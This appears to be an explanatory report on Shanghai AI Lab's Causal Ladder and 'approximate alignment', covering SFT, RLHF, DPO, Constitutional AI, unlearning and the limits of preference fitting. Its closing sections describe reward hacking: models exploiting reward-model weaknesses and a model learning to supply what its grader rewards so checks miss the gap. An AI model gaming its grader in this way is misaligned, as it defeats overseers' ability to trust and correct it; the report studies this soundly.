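# Approximate alignment of AI with human values in Shanghai AI Lab's Causal Ladder

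## What does Shanghai AI Lab mean by approximate alignment?

Researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute in China, use the term "approximate alignment" for methods that fit an AI model's behaviour to human values by statistical learning from data. In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend and by values they accept. A developer collects examples of good answers, or people's judgements of answers, and trains the model until its outputs match the pattern in them. The alignment is approximate because this training does not guarantee that the model has learned the values behind the pattern.

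The term comes from *Towards AI-45° Law*, a December 2024 roadmap by Yang, Lu and two colleagues. The paper sorts AI safety methods into three layers, with approximate alignment as the lowest, and names the scheme the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities.) The paper is a position paper with no experiments, so readers can check the ladder for consistency but will find no measurement that would confirm or refute it.

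### The AI-45° Law

The ladder serves an earlier idea, the AI-45° Law, which Bowen Zhou, the laboratory's director and a co-author of the roadmap, proposed in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes a graph with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Zhou thinks development should follow the 45-degree line over the long run, though he allows short swings to either side. He objects to a long period below the line because it means safety has fallen behind, and to a long period above it because that would hold back development and industrial use.

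Zhou complained that actual development runs well below the line. The Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* covered his speech in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both clever and trustworthy"). According to this article by Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024), Zhou contrasted exponential growth in capability with scattered safety techniques that developers apply after the fact, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and guardrails. He attributed the gap to lower investment in safety research, which gets less talent, computing power and commercial push. The December roadmap calls the result "crippled AI".

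Yang and colleagues add two kinds of threshold to the graph. Red lines mark catastrophic or irreversible outcomes. Yang and colleagues take their list of these from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. It includes autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Yellow lines are early warnings. A model below them would need only basic testing, while a model beyond them would need stricter safeguards.

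The "law" is a recommendation, not an observed regularity. Its angle is also partly figurative, since a 45-degree line means "equal rates" only if both axes share a unit, and the roadmap's graph has no units. In September 2025, Sun, Wang and colleagues plotted published benchmark scores for leading models in *R2AI*, a second position paper from the laboratory. They found capability scores well above safety scores at every major developer. This supports Zhou's complaint to the extent that a point on a safety benchmark is equivalent to a point on a capability benchmark, which is not obvious.

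Zhou has held this position since. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that he objected, in the official magazine of China's internet regulator, to companies that build models first and add guardrails later. A month later, in an interview on China's role in AI governance, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (Fan and Jiang, 2026), he said that development and safety are less like a tug-of-war than like climbing a mountain, because a climber has to check the footing at each step up.

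### Pearl's ladder and the three layers

The roadmap's three layers come from the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates the first two with aspirin and headaches, and the example can be extended to the third.

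Suppose someone keeps a diary of 200 headaches, half of them mild and half severe. With or without aspirin, the mild ones always pass within an hour and the severe ones never do. The diarist takes aspirin for 80 of the mild headaches but only 20 of the severe ones, having given up on treating severe headaches with pills. Relief therefore follows 80 of the 100 headaches treated with aspirin and 20 of the 100 left untreated. This association, written P(relief | aspirin) = 0.8 against P(relief | no aspirin) = 0.2, is a good basis for prediction, because anyone who learns that the diarist took an aspirin should expect relief.

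Intervening gives a different result from observing. Half of the headaches would pass whether the diarist took aspirin for all of them or for none. Pearl writes this as P(relief | do(aspirin)) = 0.5, where the "do" operator marks that somebody set the value from outside instead of watching it arise. Severity affected both the pill-taking and the relief, so the diary's strong correlation reflects no effect of aspirin.

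Imagining concerns a single case that has already happened, such as whether a headache that passed after an aspirin would have passed without one. Even a trial would not settle this. If half the headaches pass with the pill and half pass without it, the pill could be doing nothing, or it could be curing half of all headaches and prolonging the other half. Telling these apart requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes.

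*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) states the general rule that information from a lower rung cannot answer a question on a higher one without additional causal assumptions. But the diary alone would give the right answer about doing if the diarist had recorded how bad each headache was and we had good reason to assume that nothing else was involved. Pearl places deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, on the lowest rung, and *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) places conventional classification and regression there too.

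Yang and colleagues map one layer onto each rung:

| Layer | Pearl's rung | Question | Main methods in the 2024 roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Alignment | Association | What is this? | Supervised fine-tuning, machine unlearning |
| Intervenable | Intervention | What happens if we change X? | Learning from human or AI feedback, scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability, adversarial training |
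| Reflectable | Counterfactual | What would have happened under a different choice? | World models, value reflection, counterfactual interpretability |

Shanghai AI Lab writes that data-driven methods on the first layer "extract and fit human values within a broad space". These methods use observational data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer trains the model further on question-and-answer pairs that express the desired values. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data, such as private details or errors, without damaging the rest of the model. The roadmap's diagram also puts content moderation and hand-written safety specifications on this layer, which suggests that the layer is meant to cover more than training.

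Shanghai AI Lab argues that current models generalise poorly and reflect human value systems inaccurately, so biases and inconsistencies appear in use. It hopes the approximate alignment layer will produce a model that makes ethical decisions in complex situations, and says this will take breakthroughs in how models represent values. The two methods it names both adjust a model to a dataset, which falls somewhat short of that ambition. It also gives no measure of how close an approximate fit has to be.

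The Chinese name differs slightly in meaning from the English "approximate alignment", which mostly suggests an imprecise fit rather than broad coverage. In the July 2024 speech, Zhou called the first stage 泛对齐 (*fan duiqi*), where *fan* means broad or general, and Xinhua Silk Road translates the idea as "generally aligned".

Higher up the ladder, a model on the Intervenable Layer would let human operators trace its reasoning step by step and change it while it runs. A model on the Reflectable Layer would weigh its own decisions against alternatives and correct itself, which Yang and colleagues think present models can barely do.

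### Where does learning from human feedback belong?

The boundary of the first layer has moved twice. The method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers the second rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler related method, trains the model directly on the comparisons.

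According to Gao and colleagues, Zhou said in July 2024 that the first stage consisted mainly of the most advanced techniques for aligning AI with human preferences. Those techniques would naturally include RLHF. Five months later, the roadmap placed RLHF on the second layer, and its diagram listed DPO as a kind of RLHF. In September 2025, Sun and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the roadmap, moved both methods back to the first layer.

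Sun and colleagues' paper extends the ladder to five levels. Level 1, Alignment, includes SFT, DPO and RLHF, as well as knowledge editing (changing particular facts stored in a model) and activation steering (pushing a model's internal signals in a chosen direction as it runs). They call this kind of alignment "static and correlation-based" and say it helps against known risks but needs continual updating against new ones. At level 2, Intervention, people or monitoring systems watch a model's outputs and halt it when it crosses a threshold, and interpretability tools find unsafe internal circuits. The paper splits the old Reflectable Layer into three levels. A model at level 3 imitates safe reasoning that others have demonstrated. At level 4, its safety mechanisms adapt along with its capabilities and surroundings. At level 5, it can prove mathematically that its safety guarantees hold. Sun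 and colleagues present this as an extension of the 2024 ladder and give no argument for moving RLHF to level 1.

Pearl's rungs offer a way to check both placements, so long as one asks what exactly somebody changes and whose response they record.

When a developer uses DPO to train a model on a fixed file of comparisons, no rater sees the model's answers during training. The algorithm makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, which is curve-fitting to recorded preferences. Yang and colleagues put reinforcement learning on their second layer because it learns by trial and error, with a system acting on an environment and learning from the result. DPO on a fixed file involves no trial and error, so by their own reasoning it belongs one layer lower.

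The file may still contain the results of an experiment. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the answers a rater sees as treatments and the rater's label as the outcome, as in a drug trial. If whoever built the file drew the pairs of answers at random for each question, the labels record what raters do when someone shows them those answers, which is a fact about doing, however old the file is. If the comparisons came instead from a forum where readers chose what to read and vote on, the file resembles the headache diary, and something unrecorded about the readers may have shaped both what they saw and what they liked. So the rung that training data support depends on how people collected them, not on whether they are fixed or fresh.

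Now suppose that the developer samples new answers from the model during training, shows them to raters, updates the model and repeats. This is a real intervention on what the raters see, and it gives some causal knowledge of how seeing an answer affects a rater's verdict. That is still some way from knowledge of values. If the preferred answers are both more accurate and longer, showing them whole does not reveal which feature the raters preferred. To find out, someone would have to vary length while holding accuracy steady. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat both such correlated features and hidden common causes as obstacles to interpreting preference data causally. The verdict is also only indirect evidence of what the rater values. A tired rater may approve an answer that the same person would reject on reflection, and new comparisons collected under the same conditions repeat the error.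 Between rounds of labelling, the model is trained against a learned predictor of preferences, so its trial and error explores the predictor's responses rather than any person's.

RLHF with fresh answers is therefore partly on Pearl's second rung, and "correlation-based" is a little too sweeping for it. But the developer learns only about raters' approval of whole answers. In both cases, the developer needs further assumptions to work out which values produced that approval.

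Yang and colleagues wanted their second, "intervenable" layer to make a model's reasoning traceable and modifiable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts activation patching as an intervention, in which a researcher replaces part of a model's internal signal and watches how the output changes. This is close to what Yang and colleagues described, whereas RLHF leaves a model as opaque as before. By the same standard, though, activation steering looks out of place on level 1 of the 2025 scheme, since an engineer who steers a model intervenes directly on its internals. Sun and colleagues seem to have sorted methods more by their role in a safety system than by Pearl's rungs, with adjustments to behaviour on level 1 and oversight and interruption on level 2.

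The 2025 grouping is still better for SFT, DPO and RLHF because it puts methods with the same weakness together. The rest of this report uses "approximate alignment" in this broader sense, to mean fitting a model's behaviour to human values by statistical learning from data or feedback, without a guarantee that the model learned the values themselves. The term also includes machine unlearning, which the 2024 roadmap places on the first layer but the five levels do not mention.

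### The models of 2024

The choice of boundary affects how far up the ladder the industry appears to be. Yang and colleagues built a matrix of their three layers and five levels of trustworthiness (perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration), and placed well-known models in it. They argue that a system at the perception level needs nothing from the Reflectable Layer, one at the reasoning level needs a little, and those at higher levels need progressively more.

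Shanghai AI Lab assigns the standard recipe for open models such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and its own InternLM to the Approximate Alignment Layer. Developers pre-train these models on large amounts of safety-filtered text and then fine-tune them on examples. Reinforcement learning with people in the loop moves a model into the Intervenable Layer. The lab writes that this brings "even better performance" but gives no figures. The matrix therefore has separate entries for base models such as Llama-3 and Qwen2 and for their chat versions, Llama3-Instruct and Qwen2-Instruct. It also includes ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

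These placements reflect how developers trained the models and what kind of task the models do. The paper did not test whether a chat version was easier to inspect or correct than its base version. Under the 2025 grouping, RLHF would no longer move a chat model above the first level. That fits Zhou's estimate in the July 2024 speech that the field's work on safety and capability was mostly still at the first stage, with some attempts at the second.

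## How are values fitted from examples and human judgements?

A language model that has only been pre-trained predicts how a text will continue, so it may not answer questions well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that such a model may respond to a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in its training text. Pre-training also teaches errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers.

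Approximate alignment selects some behaviour from the much wider range that a model has already learned. People guide this selection with example answers, comparisons between answers, written principles, or text whose influence they want to remove from the model.

### Imitating example answers

The data for supervised fine-tuning are questions paired with example answers. A language model writes in small units of text, or tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, averaged over the examples:

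loss = −log p(example answer | question)

Suppose an example answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The whole answer has a probability of 0.1, and the loss is 2.30 (using natural logarithms). If training raises the last probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.61.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, by training it on example answers. They hired about 40 contractors to write the answers and trained GPT-3 for 16 passes over about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model). The model's fit to examples held back from training got worse after the first pass, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving with further passes, so even at this stage the loss, which measures that fit, was only a rough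 guide to what people wanted.

The loss also depends only on the probability the model gives to the example answer, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to clumsy answers or dangerous ones. Comparisons between answers supply some of this missing information.

### Turning comparisons into a score

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to capture in a hand-written reward formula. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the system did. For the rest,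 a second network predicted their judgements and supplied the reward.

This second network is a reward model. It gives each answer A a score r(A), and the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952, converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, and the scores do not show whether both answers are good or both are bad. A developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to minimise −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) over all the recorded comparisons.

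For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a choice of tokens. Two contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also split the contractors into groups and tested reward models on contractors inside and outside the groups they were trained on. The models predicted the choices of those inside 72.4% of the time and of those outside 69.6% of the time. A reward model therefore predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as a second contractor did.

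The scores also reflect what the developer told the raters to look for. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

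### Training against the score

The last step of RLHF trains the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For this, Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts, with no human answers or labels attached. Training maximises

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The starting model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained model's answers y, where p is the trained model's probability and p₀ the starting model's. It is zero if the models are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those the raters saw, and because without the penalty the trained model may end up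 giving only a few high-scoring answers. The number β sets the penalty's weight.

This objective has an exact solution. For a given question, the best possible model gives each answer the probability

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence of p from p*. The first term does not depend on the trained model, and the second is smallest, at zero, when p equals p*.

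Suppose that three of four raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 75% when the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(1.10/β), which is 3 to the power 1/β. If A and B are the only possible answers, the results are:

| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Final share of A, starting from 50% | Final share of A, starting from 1% |
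|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 99.8% |

At β = 1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer learns to give each one as often as the raters preferred it. At β = 0.1, a model almost always gives answer A, even if it rarely did before training. RLHF can therefore make a model give the same answer nearly every time, even when the raters were divided.

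Whether that is a fault depends on why the fourth rater disagreed. If the rater made a mistake, the developer should want A every time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time. This means a three-to-one split implies a larger reward gap of ln 3.5, or about 1.25, and training favours A even more strongly. But if the fourth rater holds a different value, the trained model almost never gives the answer that a quarter of people prefer. Both cases produce the same 75%, so they can't be distinguished using the formula.

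Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At the exact optimum, a reward gap of ln 3 would multiply the odds by 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³. A finite training run may fall far short of this, and theirs ended after 256,000 sampled answers. They also mixed ordinary pre-training text into this stage, because RLHF alone had lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks.

The two founding experiments collected most of their comparisons at different stages of training. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting judgements of the system's latest behaviour as it trained, and found that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were of outputs from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

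### Leaving out the reward model

RLHF needs at least two trained models and a great deal of sampling. Direct preference optimization avoids much of this by using the exact solution in reverse. If the optimal model follows from the reward, the reward can also be read off the optimal model. Taking logarithms of the formula for p* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

The awkward part is Z, a sum over every answer the model could possibly write, which nobody can compute in practice. But Z depends only on the question, so it is the same for A and B, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. When Rafailov and colleagues put the expression into that formula, Z cancelled:

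P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β log(p(B)/p₀(B)) − β log(p(A)/p₀(A))))

Everything on the right-hand side is a probability that the trained model or the starting model assigns to an answer already in the file. The developer can therefore train the language model directly by minimising −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer), the same loss used to fit a reward model. The language model's implied reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that answer's probability, plus a constant that makes no difference.

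Each training step is larger when the implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting. DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding single-turn conversations, though they tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

β has as strong an effect in DPO as in RLHF. When three of four raters favour A, the loss is lowest when the formula gives 75%, and at β = 0.1 this again requires the odds of A to rise by a factor of 59,049. DPO needs less computation than RLHF, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because it generates no fresh answers during training, but this also means nothing scores the new kinds of answer the model may start to give.

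### Judgements from an AI

The comparisons can also come from a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without human labels of harm. People wrote 16 principles and a model applied them. Human raters still judged helpfulness.

To produce data for supervised fine-tuning, the researchers first took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They then told the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, and repeated this several times. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and leaving them out made no noticeable difference in large models, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewrites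 and on helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judging model compared them in a multiple-choice question that included one of the principles. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label was the pair of probabilities that the judging model assigned to the answers, such as 70–30, rather than a vote for one answer. Bai and colleagues mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

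When the judging model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the model trained on them gave more extreme answers. To counter this, Bai and colleagues limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this greatly reduces the reward gap a label can imply, from 4.60 for a 99% label to 0.41 for a 60% label.

In this method, human values enter through the wording of the principles and through the judging model's interpretation of them, which it learned from human text. The principles are short enough to read and debate, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize their combined effect. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought a wider group of people should rewrite them.

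### Removing what a model knows

Machine unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, rather than change which answers it chooses. Researchers first took it up to erase particular records in response to privacy law. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied it to whole fields of hazardous knowledge, reasoning that a model without the knowledge cannot pass it on even if someone gets around its refusals.

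The data consist of a "forget" set, which represents what the model should lose, and a "retain" set, which represents what it should keep. Training minimises

forget loss + α × retain loss

where α sets how much weight preservation gets. The crudest forget loss is the supervised fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed, which makes the forget text less probable.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), usually credited to Li and colleagues, instead works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the developer first draws a random direction u and fixes a size c. The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on forget text and the point c × u. The retain loss is the squared distance between its activations on retain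 text and those of a frozen copy of the original model. Training thus leaves activations roughly unchanged on other topics but pushes them towards a meaningless value on the hazardous topic, which gives later layers little useful information about it.

One version of the paper by Li and colleagues, which calls the method CUT, chooses the direction more deliberately. It takes the activations for a prompt that describes the model as a novice in, say, penetration testing, subtracts those for a prompt that describes it as an expert, and pushes the model's activations towards the novice. It also computes the loss at a single layer and updates only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

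Human judgement enters here through the choice of the forget and retain sets, not through raters comparing answers. Li and colleagues built the forget set for biology from research papers and the one for cybersecurity from documents on GitHub, and used Wikipedia text as the retain set. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Neither loss directly measures whether the knowledge is gone, so that has to be tested afterwards.

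### What developers use in 2026

Developers now combine several of these methods. *What Broke & Why* gives the usual order as pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (by RLHF or a related method that takes less compute, such as DPO) and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This sequence does not include unlearning. In its last stage, a verifier, typically a program, checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests.

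The leading companies' disclosures are consistent with this order. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data, which would suit either RLHF or DPO. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which suggests a reward model more than DPO. Anthropic also still gives its models a written constitution. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was the first model to criticise the constitution's rule that models must obey certain hard constraints even when they consider them unethical.

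OpenAI says GPT-5.6's training included data from human trainers and reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI also uses classifiers to reduce harmful content in the training data, which keeps some knowledge out of the model instead of removing it later. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of the later GPT-6 Astra to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

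Human judgement can be several steps away from the model it shapes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, has an RLHF stage that takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, but does not use the human labels in training. An existing open reward model scores every answer, with a deduction for length, and a newer algorithm, GRPO, replaces PPO. The human preferences that shape the result come from the reward model's own training data, and the people who expressed them never saw answers from the model being trained.

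## Why does the fit stay approximate?

Some of the error in approximate alignment comes from limited data, and a reward model trained on ten times as many comparisons will usually predict the next one better. Other errors would remain no matter how much similar data was added. Different sets of values can produce the same recorded choices, and training moves a model towards answers that no rater has judged. Even when a model has learned the right behaviour, a little further training can undo it.

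### One preference, several possible causes

Suppose that in every recorded pair one answer is better by one unit of quality and also 100 words longer, and that raters choose it 75% of the time. This again implies a reward gap of about 1.10. Consider a reward of the form

r = a × quality + b × length (in hundreds of words)

This fits the data perfectly whenever a + b = 1.10. If a is 1.10 and b is zero, length doesn't affect the score. But the fit is just as good with a at zero and b at 1.10, in which case quality makes no difference and 300 words of padding raise an answer's score by 3.30. The two versions have the same loss however many pairs of this kind there are. A modest number of pairs in which the better answer is shorter would distinguish them.

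The example illustrates the rule that information from a lower rung of Pearl's ladder is not enough to answer questions on a higher rung without causal assumptions. This rule follows from the causal hierarchy theorem, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits to Bareinboim and colleagues. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) points out that no amount of observational data can replace those assumptions.

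Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three conditions that would be enough for preference data. First, the recorded label must be the one the rater would give if shown that pair of answers. Second, nothing unrecorded may influence both which answers a rater sees and which they like. Third, every combination of question and answers must have some chance of appearing. Since no dataset could cover every possible text, they relax the third condition to require only that a limited set of features, such as accuracy and tone, determines what raters like, and that every combination of those features appears.

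Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how reward models perform when some combinations of qualities are rare in the training data. They took answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated a rater whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. The reward models learned from this rater's choices without seeing the two scores. The researchers varied the correlation between the scores in the training data, then tested the models on new pairs, some drawn with the same correlation and some with a negative one.

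| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on familiar pairs and by 6.7 points on negative pairs (guessing would score 50%). A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the same file would hardly notice the decline. Correlation does not explain the whole difference, because the negative pairs were harder even with uncorrelated training data. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation is 0.63. More data would help here, because some pairs still separate the two features and a large enough file would contain many such pairs. It would not help in the example of the longer answers, where no pair separates the features.

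A correct reward would not remove the difficulty entirely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The chance of reward depends only on an action's hidden quality, but each action also has a trait that tends to accompany quality. Reinforcement learning that makes good actions more likely also tends to make the trait more common, even though the trait does not affect the reward.

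Lampinen and colleagues (2023) offer the best reply to this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They argue that a system trained only on records can still learn a strategy for discovering causes by experiment, particularly if the records include explanations, and can use it once it is able to act. This is compatible with the theorem because the new causal knowledge comes from experiments run after training. A language model might likewise learn from text how to find out what a user values, for instance by offering a short accurate answer beside a long one. But it would not know the result until it ran the experiment, and a developer would still have to get it to do so and act on what it found. Lampinen and colleagues also say that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and they expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

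### What a choice leaves out

Suppose nine raters prefer joke A by 1 unit of welfare each because it is slightly funnier, and a tenth prefers joke B by 20 because it doesn't mock their illness. B gives 11 more units of welfare in total. But if all ten always choose the joke they prefer, 90% of the labels favour A, and the fitted reward is higher for A by ln 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.1, RLHF trained to its optimum would multiply the odds of A over B by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

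Real raters are less consistent, which gives a little information about how much they care, because people who are nearly indifferent switch more often. Suppose each of the ten raters chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, with their units of welfare as rewards. A now wins 66% of the comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.654 higher than B's. But the formula is almost flat for strong preferences. If the tenth rater's stake were 5 instead of 20, the better answer would change from B to A, with total welfare favouring A by 4, yet the fitted gap would rise by only 0.003, to 0.657. More comparisons would estimate the 66% more precisely, but the fitted gap would still barely reflect the size of the tenth rater's stake.

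Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' judgements but is absent from the reward model's input, such as a rater's illness or the instructions given to different groups of raters. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that averaging over hidden context amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks an option by its total success against all the others.

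Under that rule, the ranking depends partly on which answers the developer happened to sample. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. If each pair appears equally often in the data, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.4. A fitted Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks B first, even though a majority prefers A to B. If the developer had left out C, the model would have ranked A first.

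Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, take up the loss of welfare using an idea from voting theory. Distortion is the best average welfare any policy could achieve divided by the average welfare that the learned policy delivers, in the worst case. In the example of the joke, counting zero for the answer a person likes less, B is worth 20 units in total and A is worth 9, a ratio of 2.2. (The resemblance to ln 9 is a coincidence.)

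It is debatable whether A is the wrong answer. Adding up units assumes that one unit means the same for everybody, which many economists deny. A majority vote would also choose A. But a developer who adopts majority rule should do so on purpose, and the Borda example shows that fitting a reward model does not reliably follow majority rule either.

The most promising reply is to stop treating the raters as one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide spread is a sign that there may be hidden context, and the developer can then train the AI to avoid answers that might score very badly. This would help flag a divided panel, though a choice between two answers still doesn't record whether the tenth rater's stake is 5 or 20.

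Another option is to specify whose judgement the reward model is predicting. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried this on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used a version to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that every pair of answers had a verdict on both objectives. Each training label came with its objective, and the researchers varied how often the objective matched the kind of conversation. When the two always matched, as in the original dataset, three different reward models all scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, such as judging the harmlessness of an answer to an ordinary request for help. All three improved as the researchers mixed in mismatched examples, so more data did help when it paired objectives with new kinds of conversation. The best model had a separate output for each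 objective and a training penalty that discouraged it from relying on the kind of conversation.

### Pushing on an imperfect score

A reward model's mistakes matter more once a developer uses it to train another model. Training shifts that model's answers towards those with high scores, including those whose scores are too high. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it.

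*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, the researchers let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human raters, so that they could compare the score they were optimising with the true one. The gold score first rose as the trained model moved away from its starting point, and then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning is

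change in gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants. Setting the derivative, a − b − b log d, to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = exp(a/b), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far from the start. A real developer has no gold score to plot and sees only the proxy, so nothing marks the peak.

The constants depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset, so more comparisons can move the peak, though the researchers found no simple rule for the effect of data. The peak also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

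Developers can respond by stopping early or, as Christiano and colleagues did, by collecting fresh judgements as the model changes. Both work only if the gap between score and intention shows up in the answers somebody checks. That condition fails if the model has learned to work out what its grader will reward and to supply it, because such a model behaves as intended wherever the grader rewards the right thing.

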